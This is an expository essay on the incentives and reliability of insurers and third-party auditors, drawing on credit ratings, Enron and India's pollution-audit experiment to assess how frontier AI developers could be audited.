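The fire insurers of Philadelphia could learn from their mistakes because houses burned often. An insurer of 10,000 shop chatbots could learn in the same way. If it set its prices for a claim rate of 2 per cent and the actual rate was 4 per cent, it would pay about 400 claims a year instead of about 200, and would discover within a year or so that its prices were too low.

Catastrophes don't provide this feedback. Suppose an insurer thinks the chance of each frontier developer causing a catastrophe in a given year is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 500. It then watches ten developers for ten years and nothing happens. The chance of such a record is 90 per cent if the lower figure is right and 82 per cent if the higher one is. The insurer should therefore raise its probability that the lower figure is right only from 50 to about 52.5 per cent.

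A lenient auditor may also go unpunished for a long time. An insurer that approves a developer with a 1 in 500 yearly risk of a claim has a 98 per cent chance of going ten years without one. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl blames a similar delay for the conduct of the credit-rating agencies before 2008, whose penalties for bad ratings were about a decade away.

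Premiums give developers even less incentive to reduce the risk of a catastrophe when the damage would far exceed the policy limit. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage and the policy pays at most $1 billion. Cutting the risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 would save society $100 million a year on average, but the fair premium would fall only from $2 million to $1 million, so the developer would gain a hundredth of the benefit. Raising the limit helps only up to the amount the insurer can pay, because any larger claim would bankrupt it regardless of size.

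A developer could find more capital by issuing catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes. Investors would put up money in advance, receive regular payments, and lose what they put up if a defined AI disaster occurred. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover disasters and charge developers compulsory fees based on their risk. Both schemes could raise the amount at stake, but somebody would still have to estimate the risk with hardly any claims to learn from. Trout also acknowledges that no insurer or government could pay out after a disaster that ended civilisation.

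An insurer can send in engineers instead of waiting for claims. But the premium is only as accurate as their inspection, and years may pass before a loss reveals a mistake. Fortune (2026) published an argument that insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, and that independent verification would let an insurance market develop. If so, compulsory insurance would depend on third-party audits and could hardly replace them.

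Insurers have so far mostly moved away from AI risk. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. New standard forms for excluding AI took effect in January 2026. As an exception, Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re offer cover through Google Cloud, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that a division of Munich Re also sells AI liability cover to small and medium businesses, for accidents such as water damage from a chatbot's faulty installation guide. An insurer can price such ordinary accidents without auditing a frontier developer. The developers have little need for insurance unless the law requires it because,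 as Hinder notes, they are large enough to bear most losses and know far more about the risk than any insurer.

### When a second party is stricter than a paid certifier

A certifier paid by the company it audits can lose that client by delivering bad news. If the client pays $2 million a year, a modest fine won't outweigh the fee. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000, according to Scholl. A certifier might lose more through damage to its reputation, but an insurer with a $500 million policy faces a direct loss. If a breach adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a full claim, it costs the insurer $10 million a year on average, so the insurer would do better to give up a policy that earns $2 million than to overlook the breach.

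A customer or insurer has a strong reason to audit strictly only if it would bear the loss from a missed breach itself, soon enough for its managers to care. Some firms that sell insurance don't bear that loss. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* describes managing general agents, which arrange policies while a reinsurer pays the claims. The auditor also needs enough access to find the breach and the ability to walk away from the deal. A hospital that can switch to another supplier may therefore judge a medical chatbot's errors more strictly than a certifier that depends on the chatbot's maker for its income. The hospital's advantage largely disappears for risks such as theft of a model or help with a biological weapon, because most of the harm falls on people outside the contract.

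Even a strict second party may not tell the public what it finds. A liability insurer has a particular reason to stay silent, because a published finding could help victims win claims that the insurer must pay. But if a developer had to disclose who insures it, for how much and with which exclusions, it would find a sudden loss of cover hard to hide. Outsiders might still not be able to tell whether the insurer had found a breach or had stopped insuring AI.

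## When does a third-party certifier have reason to tell the truth?

Unlike an insurer, which can keep quiet about a breach it finds, a third-party certifier has to deliver a verdict, because it sells verdicts that outsiders believe. But its customer is usually the firm under inspection, which wants to pass. Economists who model certifiers as businesses have reached different conclusions about whether competition makes certifiers more or less truthful.

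### An honest certificate with little in it

In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied markets where sellers know how good their products are but buyers don't, and where certifiers don't lie but can choose how much to reveal. Lizzeri showed that in some of these markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard.

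Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and testing costs the certifier nothing. If the certifier publishes exact values, its most profitable fee is $25. Sellers with products worth more than $50 pay for a test, and the rest sell untested for $25, the average value of the untested products. Half of all sellers pay, so the certifier earns $12.50 per product on the market.

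Now suppose the certifier gives every product the same certificate, and buyers assume an uncertified product is worthless. If every seller buys the certificate, a certified product sells for $50, the average value. Even the seller of a $90 product will pay a fee just under $50, because the product would sell for nothing without a certificate. The certifier earns almost four times as much as before, and buyers learn nothing. If some products were harmful, the certifier would gain by screening those out, and its certificate would then show that a product had met a minimal standard.

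A rival certifier could undermine this arrangement by offering the seller of the $90 product an exact valuation for $30, leaving the seller with $60. Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything.

The monopolist in this example is also hard to corrupt, because sellers have no reason to bribe a certifier that gives everyone the same result (*Opacity and Honest Certification*, 2013). But if sellers can choose the quality of their products, giving everyone the same result leaves them no reason to improve it.

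### Fees high enough to resist a bribe

In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) drops the assumption that the certifier is honest. The certifier in this model can either test a product and publish its true value, or take a bribe and give the product the top rating without testing it. Buyers discover the true value after using the product, and they never again believe a certifier that has lied.

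With the same products and a $25 fee, the seller of a worthless product gets $25 without a certificate and $100 with a false top rating, so the seller will pay a bribe of up to $75. Honest work earns the certifier an average of $12.50 per product. The certifier refuses the bribe only if its future business is worth at least six rounds of honest income, which requires it to value each round's income at 86 per cent or more of the previous round's.

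With values on a scale from 0 to 1, the general condition is

δ ≥ λ(1 − *p*) / (λ(1 − *p*) + (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*)).

Here δ is the weight on the next round's income, *p* is the fee, *c* is the cost of a test, and λ is what a dollar of bribe is worth to the certifier. This value is 1 if the seller can hand over cash, and lower if the seller has to pay indirectly, such as through a contract for other work.

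Low fees make it harder for a certifier to stay honest. At a fee of $10, an honest certifier's income falls to $8 per product, while the largest bribe rises to $90 because an untested product now sells for only $10. To stay honest, the certifier then has to look more than eleven rounds ahead. The fee that best protects honesty is about $29, slightly more than a monopolist would choose to charge.

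Competition makes honesty harder too. If two certifiers share the market at a $25 fee, each earns an average of $6.25 per round but can still collect a $75 bribe, so each has to look twelve rounds ahead for its fees to match the bribe. Strausz concluded that honest certification is a natural monopoly. Lizzeri's model favours competition partly because certifiers in it always keep their word.

In Strausz's model, firms also have reason to hire a certifier when they could build reputations of their own, because a certifier stands to lose the future fees of all its clients but can take a bribe from only one at a time. With ten producers selling in turn, buyers can trust a producer's own word only if the producer values each round at least 96 per cent as much as the one before, while a certifier needs only 85 per cent. With two producers, each sells so often that 82 per cent is enough, and the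 certifier has no advantage. By this argument, an outside certifier adds less in an industry with very few firms, such as frontier AI. But the model assumes that buyers learn the truth after every sale, and they would rarely learn whether an AI developer had followed its safety rules.

### Shopping for a favourable rating

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models the agencies that rate bonds and other investments for their risk of default. In the model, an agency examines an investment and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so the agency earns its fee only when the rating is good.

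In one model of credit ratings, an agency inflates a rating if the fee is worth more than the reputation it expects to lose. Some investors recognize this incentive, while others take every rating at face value. The agency has the most reason to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults expose false ratings.

Ratings shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose that half of all investments are good, that each agency judges 80 per cent of them correctly, and that the agencies' errors are independent. If each issuer asks one agency, an investment with a good rating has an 80 per cent chance of being good. If each issuer asks three agencies and publishes only the best rating, 49 per cent of bad investments get at least one good rating, and the chance that an investment with a good rating is good falls to 67 per cent.

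Issuers can disclose ratings selectively only if outsiders can't tell which ratings they obtained. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, found that issuers have to disclose any rating that the market knows they obtained, just as firms do in Milgrom's unravelling argument. If investors knew that an issuer had approached three agencies but published only one rating, they would ask about the other two.

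In Bolton and colleagues' model, two honest rating agencies serve investors less well than one honest agency, because the issuer can pick the more flattering rating, but better than a monopoly that inflates its ratings. Some evidence suggests that competition did harm in practice. Competition Policy International cites research by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, who found that ratings became higher and less accurate as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share.

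In 2008, the three main credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to collect fees upfront. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still suppress bad ratings unless every rating becomes public. An agency that is paid regardless of what it finds also has less reason to work carefully, so Bolton and colleagues suggest oversight of its methods.

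### When lying pays

These models share a simple condition. A certifier has reason to stay honest if

fee gained by passing a bad client < chance of exposure × future income lost.

Suppose a certifier expects $40 million in future income, $1 million from each of 40 clients. One client deserves to fail and will leave if it does, so passing it saves $1 million. If being exposed would lose the certifier all its clients, passing that client loses money on average once the chance of exposure is above one in 40, or 2.5 per cent. In general, honesty is more profitable when the chance of exposure is greater than the client's share of the certifier's income.

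A certifier has less reason to tell the truth when harm takes longer to appear, because it keeps collecting fees in the meantime. If it values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, losing its business in ten years matters only 35 per cent as much to it as losing it now.

| Client's share of the certifier's income | Chance of exposure needed if harm appears at once | Chance needed if harm appears after ten years |
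|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (one of 40 equal clients) | 2.5% | 7% |
| 25% (one of four equal clients) | 25% | 72% |
| 60% | 60% | Even certain exposure is not enough |

The person who signs the report may have even less reason than the firm to protect the firm's long-term reputation. A partner who will retire in five years may lose nothing if that reputation collapses in ten, unless a court or professional body can still penalize them.

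### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), which summarises a Senate investigation, reports that the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products like these. The agencies later downgraded to junk 93 per cent of the securities backed by subprime (high-risk) mortgages that were issued in 2006 with the top rating, AAA, and 91 per cent of those issued in 2007.

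The credit rating agencies met few of the conditions for honesty. A few banks brought them most of their subprime mortgage business. Bolton and colleagues cite a sample examined by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which 12 banks arranged 80 per cent of the deals. A bank that disliked a rating could therefore threaten to withdraw many future deals as well as the one under review.

Penalties were also unlikely to come soon. One witness told the Senate investigators that a banker, asked about a deal, had replied "IBG-YBG", short for "I'll be gone, you'll be gone". When a hedge fund sued over the collapse of one AAA-rated product, the court dropped the agencies from the case because the law didn't allow private suits against them, even for reckless ratings.

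The agencies could also lose investors' trust without losing their customers. Regulations tied banks' capital requirements partly to the ratings of their investments and barred some pension funds from buying anything below a certain grade. An issuer therefore needed a good rating even if sophisticated investors had stopped believing it. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that issuers could not have sold the securities without the agencies' approval.

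But a wrong rating doesn't prove that the agency lied. The agencies had little data on how the new kinds of mortgage would perform, and their models badly underestimated defaults. Part of the failure was therefore a low *a*, the chance of seeing a problem. The internal documents suggest that *r*, the chance of reporting it, was low too. Standard & Poor's (S&P) adopted a stricter model for mortgage securities in July 2006 but chose not to retest those it had already rated. One of its analysts complained of having to "massage" the figures "to preserve market share". A managing director at Moody's wrote that the errors made the company look incompetent, corrupt or a bit of both, and that description seems roughly accurate.

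The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends payment by issuers, found that securities with higher credit ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage market. Investors could still use the ratings to compare securities, but it was a mistake to think that AAA meant almost no risk.

### What happened when issuers began to pay

The boom had many causes, so we can't tell from it how much it mattered who paid for ratings. An earlier change gives a cleaner test. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

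While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A change in the economy or in the quality of bonds should have affected both agencies, so it wouldn't explain why the gap closed. The published version (2012) reports that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the temptation to inflate ratings was greatest.

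The average rise was only about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the interest rate that issuers paid by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Payment by issuers seems to have biased S&P's judgement without leading it to sell false ratings. The much larger failures before 2008 required additional causes, such as a few dominant clients and a poorly understood product.

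The higher ratings might also have been more accurate, because issuers who pay an agency may tell it more. Bonsall's *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* studied the same switches and found that when agencies paid by issuers were more optimistic, the companies went on to earn higher profits. On this view, payment by the audited firm raises *a* but puts pressure on *r*. The two studies are compatible, since an agency could learn more from its clients and also favour them.

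Mählmann (2011) found in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* that firms with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than similar firms, but didn't default less often. This is a reason to doubt that better information explains most of the generosity in their ratings. Investors also paid less for these firms' bonds than the ratings would suggest, so they seem to have partly allowed for the favourable treatment.

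Seller-paid certification does have one advantage. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when sellers buy certificates, a missing one suggests that the seller has something to hide. If buyers commission the tests, a missing certificate may only mean that no buyer wanted to pay for one.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Audit clients can also offer their auditors other work. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding losses and debts. Enron also paid Andersen $27 million for consulting, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). In February 2001, Andersen's staff discussed the conflicts of interest facing Enron's finance chief, who was earning money from a partnership that did business with the company. Fox News (2015) reports that they decided Andersen could manage the risks, and estimated that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year.

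CFO magazine reported that Andersen's chief executive denied the fees had affected the audit. Nobody can rerun the audit without the consulting fees, but the reputation condition suggests why they might matter. A large accounting firm can withstand losing any one client, but the partner who manages the account, or the local office that depends on it, may not be able to. Consulting also lets the client punish its auditor more quietly, because it can cancel a consulting contract without having to explain a change of auditor to investors.

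In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act severely restricted the other services, such as consulting, that American auditors could sell to their audit clients. Strausz argued that this could backfire, since an auditor with less future income has less to lose from a scandal. The effect of consulting income depends on which clients it comes from. If every client spends twice as much, the auditor has more to lose and each client's share of its income stays the same. If one client buys most of the consulting, that client's share rises and so does its leverage over the auditor. Andersen's relationship with Enron looks more like the second case.

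### Why most auditors might still be honest

Defenders of the rating agencies argue that no single fee should be worth the risk of misleading investors, because a rating is worth nothing once investors stop believing it. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer-paid vs. investor-paid ratings* describes this argument before citing evidence against it. The argument is reasonable, and it holds for an agency that has 40 clients paying equal fees and would be exposed quickly, since the agency would be risking 39 fees to keep one.

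Financial auditing is closer to this ideal than mortgage ratings were. A large accounting firm has many clients, and a company that invents its profits tends to run out of cash. Strausz considers documented cases of certifiers taking bribes, or the equivalent, to be relatively rare, though undetected cases would not be documented. The penalty can also destroy a firm, as it did when Andersen's clients left after Enron. That gave other auditors a strong reason to be careful, but Andersen had faced the same threat while it was auditing Enron.

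Professional rules help by making a bad audit easier to prove. American auditors have to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and both government agencies and professional bodies regulate them (Congressional Research Service, 2002). An inspector can check an auditor's working papers against the standards before the client goes bankrupt, so bad audits are more likely to be exposed, and sooner. Partners remain personally liable even after they leave the firm. Rick Antle, an accounting professor quoted by the Los Angeles Times, said that auditors will have no clients if they refuse too often but could go to jail if they always agree.

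Money and Banking argues that the restrictions on auditors' other services have worked so far. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, since nobody knows how many frauds honest auditors have prevented.

Pressure also seems to have worked on rating agencies, at least for ordinary corporate bonds. *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards* found that standards became stricter around 2002, when accounting scandals brought more scrutiny from regulators and investors. By 2007, ratings of safer corporate bonds had fallen by 1.3 notches (steps on the rating scale) for companies of the same quality. In the same years, the agencies gave AAA ratings to thousands of mortgage securities that later failed. Concern for reputation may therefore keep a certifier honest in one part of its business but not in another, where the products are new and a few clients bring in most of the money.

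### Few developers and few auditors

Auditing frontier AI resembles rating mortgage securities more than ordinary financial auditing, because there are only a few developers and an auditor that specialises in them will depend heavily on each. Suppose an auditor has three equal clients and expects $60 million in future income, all of which it would lose if it were caught passing a client that should have failed. Failing a client that then leaves costs it $20 million, so it has a financial reason to be honest only if the chance of exposure is above one in three. The chance might be that high when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, since millions of people use it. That is much less likely when a developer has skipped a promised security check, because outsiders might never find out.

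If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, liability could give the auditor enough reason to be honest only if exposure cost it another $140 million on top of its lost business. A small auditor couldn't pay that, but a large accounting firm could, and it would depend less on any one developer. However, its size would help keep it honest only if a scandal in AI auditing also drove away clients from its other work.

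Having few auditors helps keep them honest in one way, because a developer that fails an audit has few others to turn to. If only one in four failed clients would leave, failing a client would cost the specialist auditor $5 million on average, and a 10 per cent chance of losing $60 million would be enough to keep it honest. Shopping for a lenient auditor would also be easier to spot. A rule that developers must disclose every audit they commission, including unfinished ones, would let outsiders ask about missing reports. But a sole auditor might set a very low standard, as in Lizzeri's model, unless someone else decided what its certificate had to show.

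The threat to close an auditor down is also weaker when there are few auditors. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. If there were only two licensed AI auditors, revoking one's licence would give the other a monopoly and might leave the closed firm's clients waiting for certificates.

Legal privileges could further weaken a certifier's incentive to tell the truth. Under the proposals for independent verification organisations that Scholl criticises, certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. A developer would then want the certificate even if nobody trusted it, as banks wanted ratings that regulations required. Scholl adds that some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly checked product because they would take the light checking as a sign that the developer has concentrated on features. An auditor in such a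 market could keep its clients even after losing the public's trust.

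## What changes when the audited firm no longer picks and pays its auditor?

If certifiers go easy on clients who can replace them, taking that power away should make their reports more honest. The studies of bond ratings point this way, but when two agencies rated a bond differently, researchers couldn't easily tell which was right. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a better test in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at about half of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, then sent other people to measure the pollution again.

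### Audits that nobody believed

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered plants that were likely to pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules looked strict. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. A plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

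But plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the visits, samples and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Some said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review. Industry asked the court to scrap the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up, but the court refused.

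### The new rules

The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly chose 233 plants, mostly textile factories, for a new system. The other 240 carried on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900) per plant from a central pool. This covered the cost of a proper audit and left a modest profit.
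- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Average pay stayed the same.

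Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had no warning, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

### How false the old reports were

The clearest results concern particulates, the fine dust in factory smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit, but according to the backchecks only 41 per cent were.

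The false readings also clustered just under the limit. Under the old system, 73 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the backcheck readings. The auditors were probably making up numbers that passed without looking suspiciously good. If plants had been aiming to pollute just under the limit, or if most of them could barely meet it, the backcheck readings would have clustered there too. Auditors even reported narrow passes for some very clean plants, perhaps because making up a number cost less than measuring properly.

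The regulator therefore learned almost nothing from a clean report on particulates. Even if every plant within the limit received a clean report, only 44 per cent of plants with clean reports complied, compared with 41 per cent of all plants.

The table gives approximate results for eight air and water pollutants together. The last two rows assume that auditors never reported a breach where there was none.

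| | Plant hired its auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the backcheck | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| False passes, as a share of all readings | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Share of breaches that the auditor reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a reported pass was correct | 66% | 92% |

The new system cut false passes by about 80 per cent. The share of breaches that auditors reported rose from about 0.35 to 0.86. This share is the product *ar* from the measure of credibility, the chance that an auditor both sees a breach and reports it. The old system seems to have encouraged auditors to skip measurements, which lowers *a*, and to hide results, which lowers *r*.

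In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39 per cent of auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of backcheck readings.

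### Which plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, J-PAL, reports the fall as 28 per cent. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

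The size of the fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers thought those readings were genuine, because the same plants had a history of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Plants slightly over the limit probably had little reason to clean up, since the regulator's penalties gave them little to fear from an honest audit. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with more than 70 per cent for plants above ten times the limit.

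Plants could also avoid the audit altogether. Each year, roughly 30 per cent of plants in both groups filed no report. Some claimed the rules didn't apply to them, and some had closed. The researchers found signs that some especially dirty plants under the old system didn't file. An outsider who looked only at the filed reports would have missed these plants, even if the auditors were honest.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They warned that these figures depend on strong assumptions, and that the results might weaken over time if auditors and backcheckers began to collude.

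### Would any one part have been enough?

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because the sample was too small to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues doubted that some parts would work alone.

Higher pay alone would let an auditor keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Plants would still prefer to hire auditors known to be lenient if backchecks were the only change. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

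Assigned auditors can also take bribes. Suppose a plant offers its auditor $500 for a false pass, and losing certification would cost the auditor $5,000 in future profit. If nobody checks the readings, the auditor gains $500 by accepting. If a backcheck has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the false pass and the auditor would then lose certification, the expected loss is $1,000. That is more than the bribe, so the auditor does better to refuse.

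The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. Auditors had reported falling pollution at plants under the new system during the first year, but their readings jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those at the other plants when accuracy pay began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a backcheck at another of their clients under that system, perhaps because they realised somebody might check their other readings too.

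The experiment was possible because a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment a few days later, the law set a numerical limit for passing, and there were enough plants that a few unusual ones were unlikely to explain the difference in the auditors' reports.

### Evidence from supplier factories

Audits of factories that supply global brands give some idea of how each feature of an audit matters. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses records of 16,795 audits by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The audits covered 5,819 factories in 66 countries and checked for problems such as child labour, excessive hours and blocked fire exits. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

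The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results. They also allowed for factories improving from one audit to the next.

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| A member of the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
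| The most trained member had taken one more course in auditing | 2% more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team included both women and men | 7% more than all-male teams |

Teams with longer-serving auditors also recorded more violations, though each extra year made less difference than the one before. Having a member with a graduate degree made no clear difference.

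Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors look for the problems they noticed last time and may become friendly with managers. Female auditors may hear more from workers, because most workers in industries such as clothing are women, and auditors told the researchers that female workers speak more openly to women. The data can't confirm these explanations.

Nobody went back to these factories to count the actual violations, so a longer list of violations might sometimes reflect fussier auditors. The company also assigned auditors mainly by language and availability rather than at random, which makes it less likely that the strictest auditors always went to the worst factories, but doesn't rule it out.

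The link with payment is much weaker than the effect of the whole package in Gujarat, where auditors under the new system reported nearly twice as many breaches. In the supplier data, auditors recorded only about 9 per cent more violations when brands paid than when suppliers did. One reason may be that the brand usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid didn't necessarily have the power to choose a more lenient auditor. The auditing company also had business with the brands to protect. Changing who pays may do little if the audited firm keeps its other sources of power over the auditor, or if it had little power to begin with.

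Even a brand that pays may not receive everything the auditors found. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that they had been asked to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones by phone or email and leave them out of the report. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors certified it under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Locked exits and barred windows, which the standard prohibited, trapped some of the workers.

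### What governments adopted

Gujarat's regulator approved the new audit system in 2012, but the change needed the High Court's agreement, so it took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said the new rules would also require double-checks of auditors' work.

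3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves instead of sending people to re-measure pollution as planned. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have prevented it from adopting the rest.

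The experiment therefore doesn't show how honest audits are under the system Gujarat adopted. An assigned auditor can't lose a client by reporting a breach, but without backchecks it is less likely to be caught taking a bribe or skipping the measurements.

Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but kept letting plants certify their own compliance. Neither had an existing group of third-party auditors, and both could have faced legal challenges for changing their rules.

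In August 2025, India's environment ministry issued national rules that create a profession of registered environmental auditors. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that the rules provide for random assignment of auditors and are meant to supplement government inspections. It says the rules' success will depend partly on having enough capable, independent auditors. Law and Other Things' legal analysis, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

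Regulators can also rely less on auditors by using instruments. Gujarat has fitted factories with monitors that continuously send the state particulate readings. In Surat, the state randomly assigned half of 344 monitored factories to a market in pollution permits, and those factories cut their emissions by 20 to 30 per cent compared with the others. Both groups were monitored, so the trial shows the effect of the market and not of the monitors, but the market needed readings that people could trust.

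### Could this work for a handful of AI developers?

Random assignment could work with very few auditors. If a draw decides which of four approved auditors examines a developer, an auditor gains nothing from a reputation for leniency. The developer must have no say over which auditors are approved, though, and the draw must exclude any auditor that also consults for the developer.

A new auditor would need time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time in complicated settings like this. The supplier data give a reason not to keep the same people on an audit too long, but a firm could keep the assignment and change some of its staff.

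A central pool could pay AI auditors too, regardless of who contributes the money. Setting the fee would be harder than in Gujarat, where the researchers could add up the cost of visits and laboratory tests, because nobody can say as precisely how much work a thorough audit of an AI developer requires. A flat fee would also let auditors make more profit by doing less work, unless someone checks it.

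Backchecks are the hardest part to copy because there is no agreed measure of compliance. But a second team could recheck many of the facts in an audit, such as whether the company ran a promised test before release, whether it tested the version it released, and how many employees could copy the model. Because there are only a few developers, the regulator could sample individual claims instead of companies.

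Suppose an audit covers 200 specific promises and a second team rechecks 40 of them, chosen at random. The second team should find about 12 false passes if the auditor is as unreliable as those under Gujarat's old system, and about two if the auditor is as accurate as those under the new one. That difference is large enough to identify a bad auditor from a single audit, provided the developer has made enough specific promises and gives the second team the same access it gave the auditor.

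Paying AI companies' auditors for accuracy would need more care. Gujarat's formula averaged an auditor's errors across pollutants. Under a similar formula, an AI company's auditor could correctly judge whether the company had kept 199 minor promises, miss that it had skipped its tests for biological weapons, and still earn the full bonus. The regulator would have to give the most serious promises much more weight or recheck every one of those promises.

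Some of the most important questions in an AI audit, such as whether a safeguard is strong enough, are matters of judgement on which two careful auditors could honestly disagree. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to guess what the other would say. A regulator could limit the bonus to agreement on facts that a second team can check, and publish both opinions on the rest.

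Researchers would struggle to tell whether these changes worked. A trial with six developers would have three in each group, so one unusually careful company could decide the result. Researchers could still compare auditors' findings with backchecks to see whether reports became more accurate, but showing that the developers had become safer would be much harder.

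## How far can frontier AI developers' own safety reports be trusted?

Most of what outsiders know about safety at frontier AI developers comes from the developers themselves. Their reports can run to hundreds of pages, and some contain admissions that embarrassed the company. But each developer largely decides what to test, what to publish and how to describe the results.

### What developers publish

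When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card or model card, which describes what the model can do and how the company tested it. In October 2026, Google published a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a separate 217-page report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control over the model, and includes tests by both Google and outsiders.

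Developers compare their test results with the thresholds in their safety frameworks. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the blogger Zvi, Google could not rule out that Argon without safeguards was approaching Google's thresholds for helping with serious cyberattacks and biological harm. Google said it had added safeguards in response.

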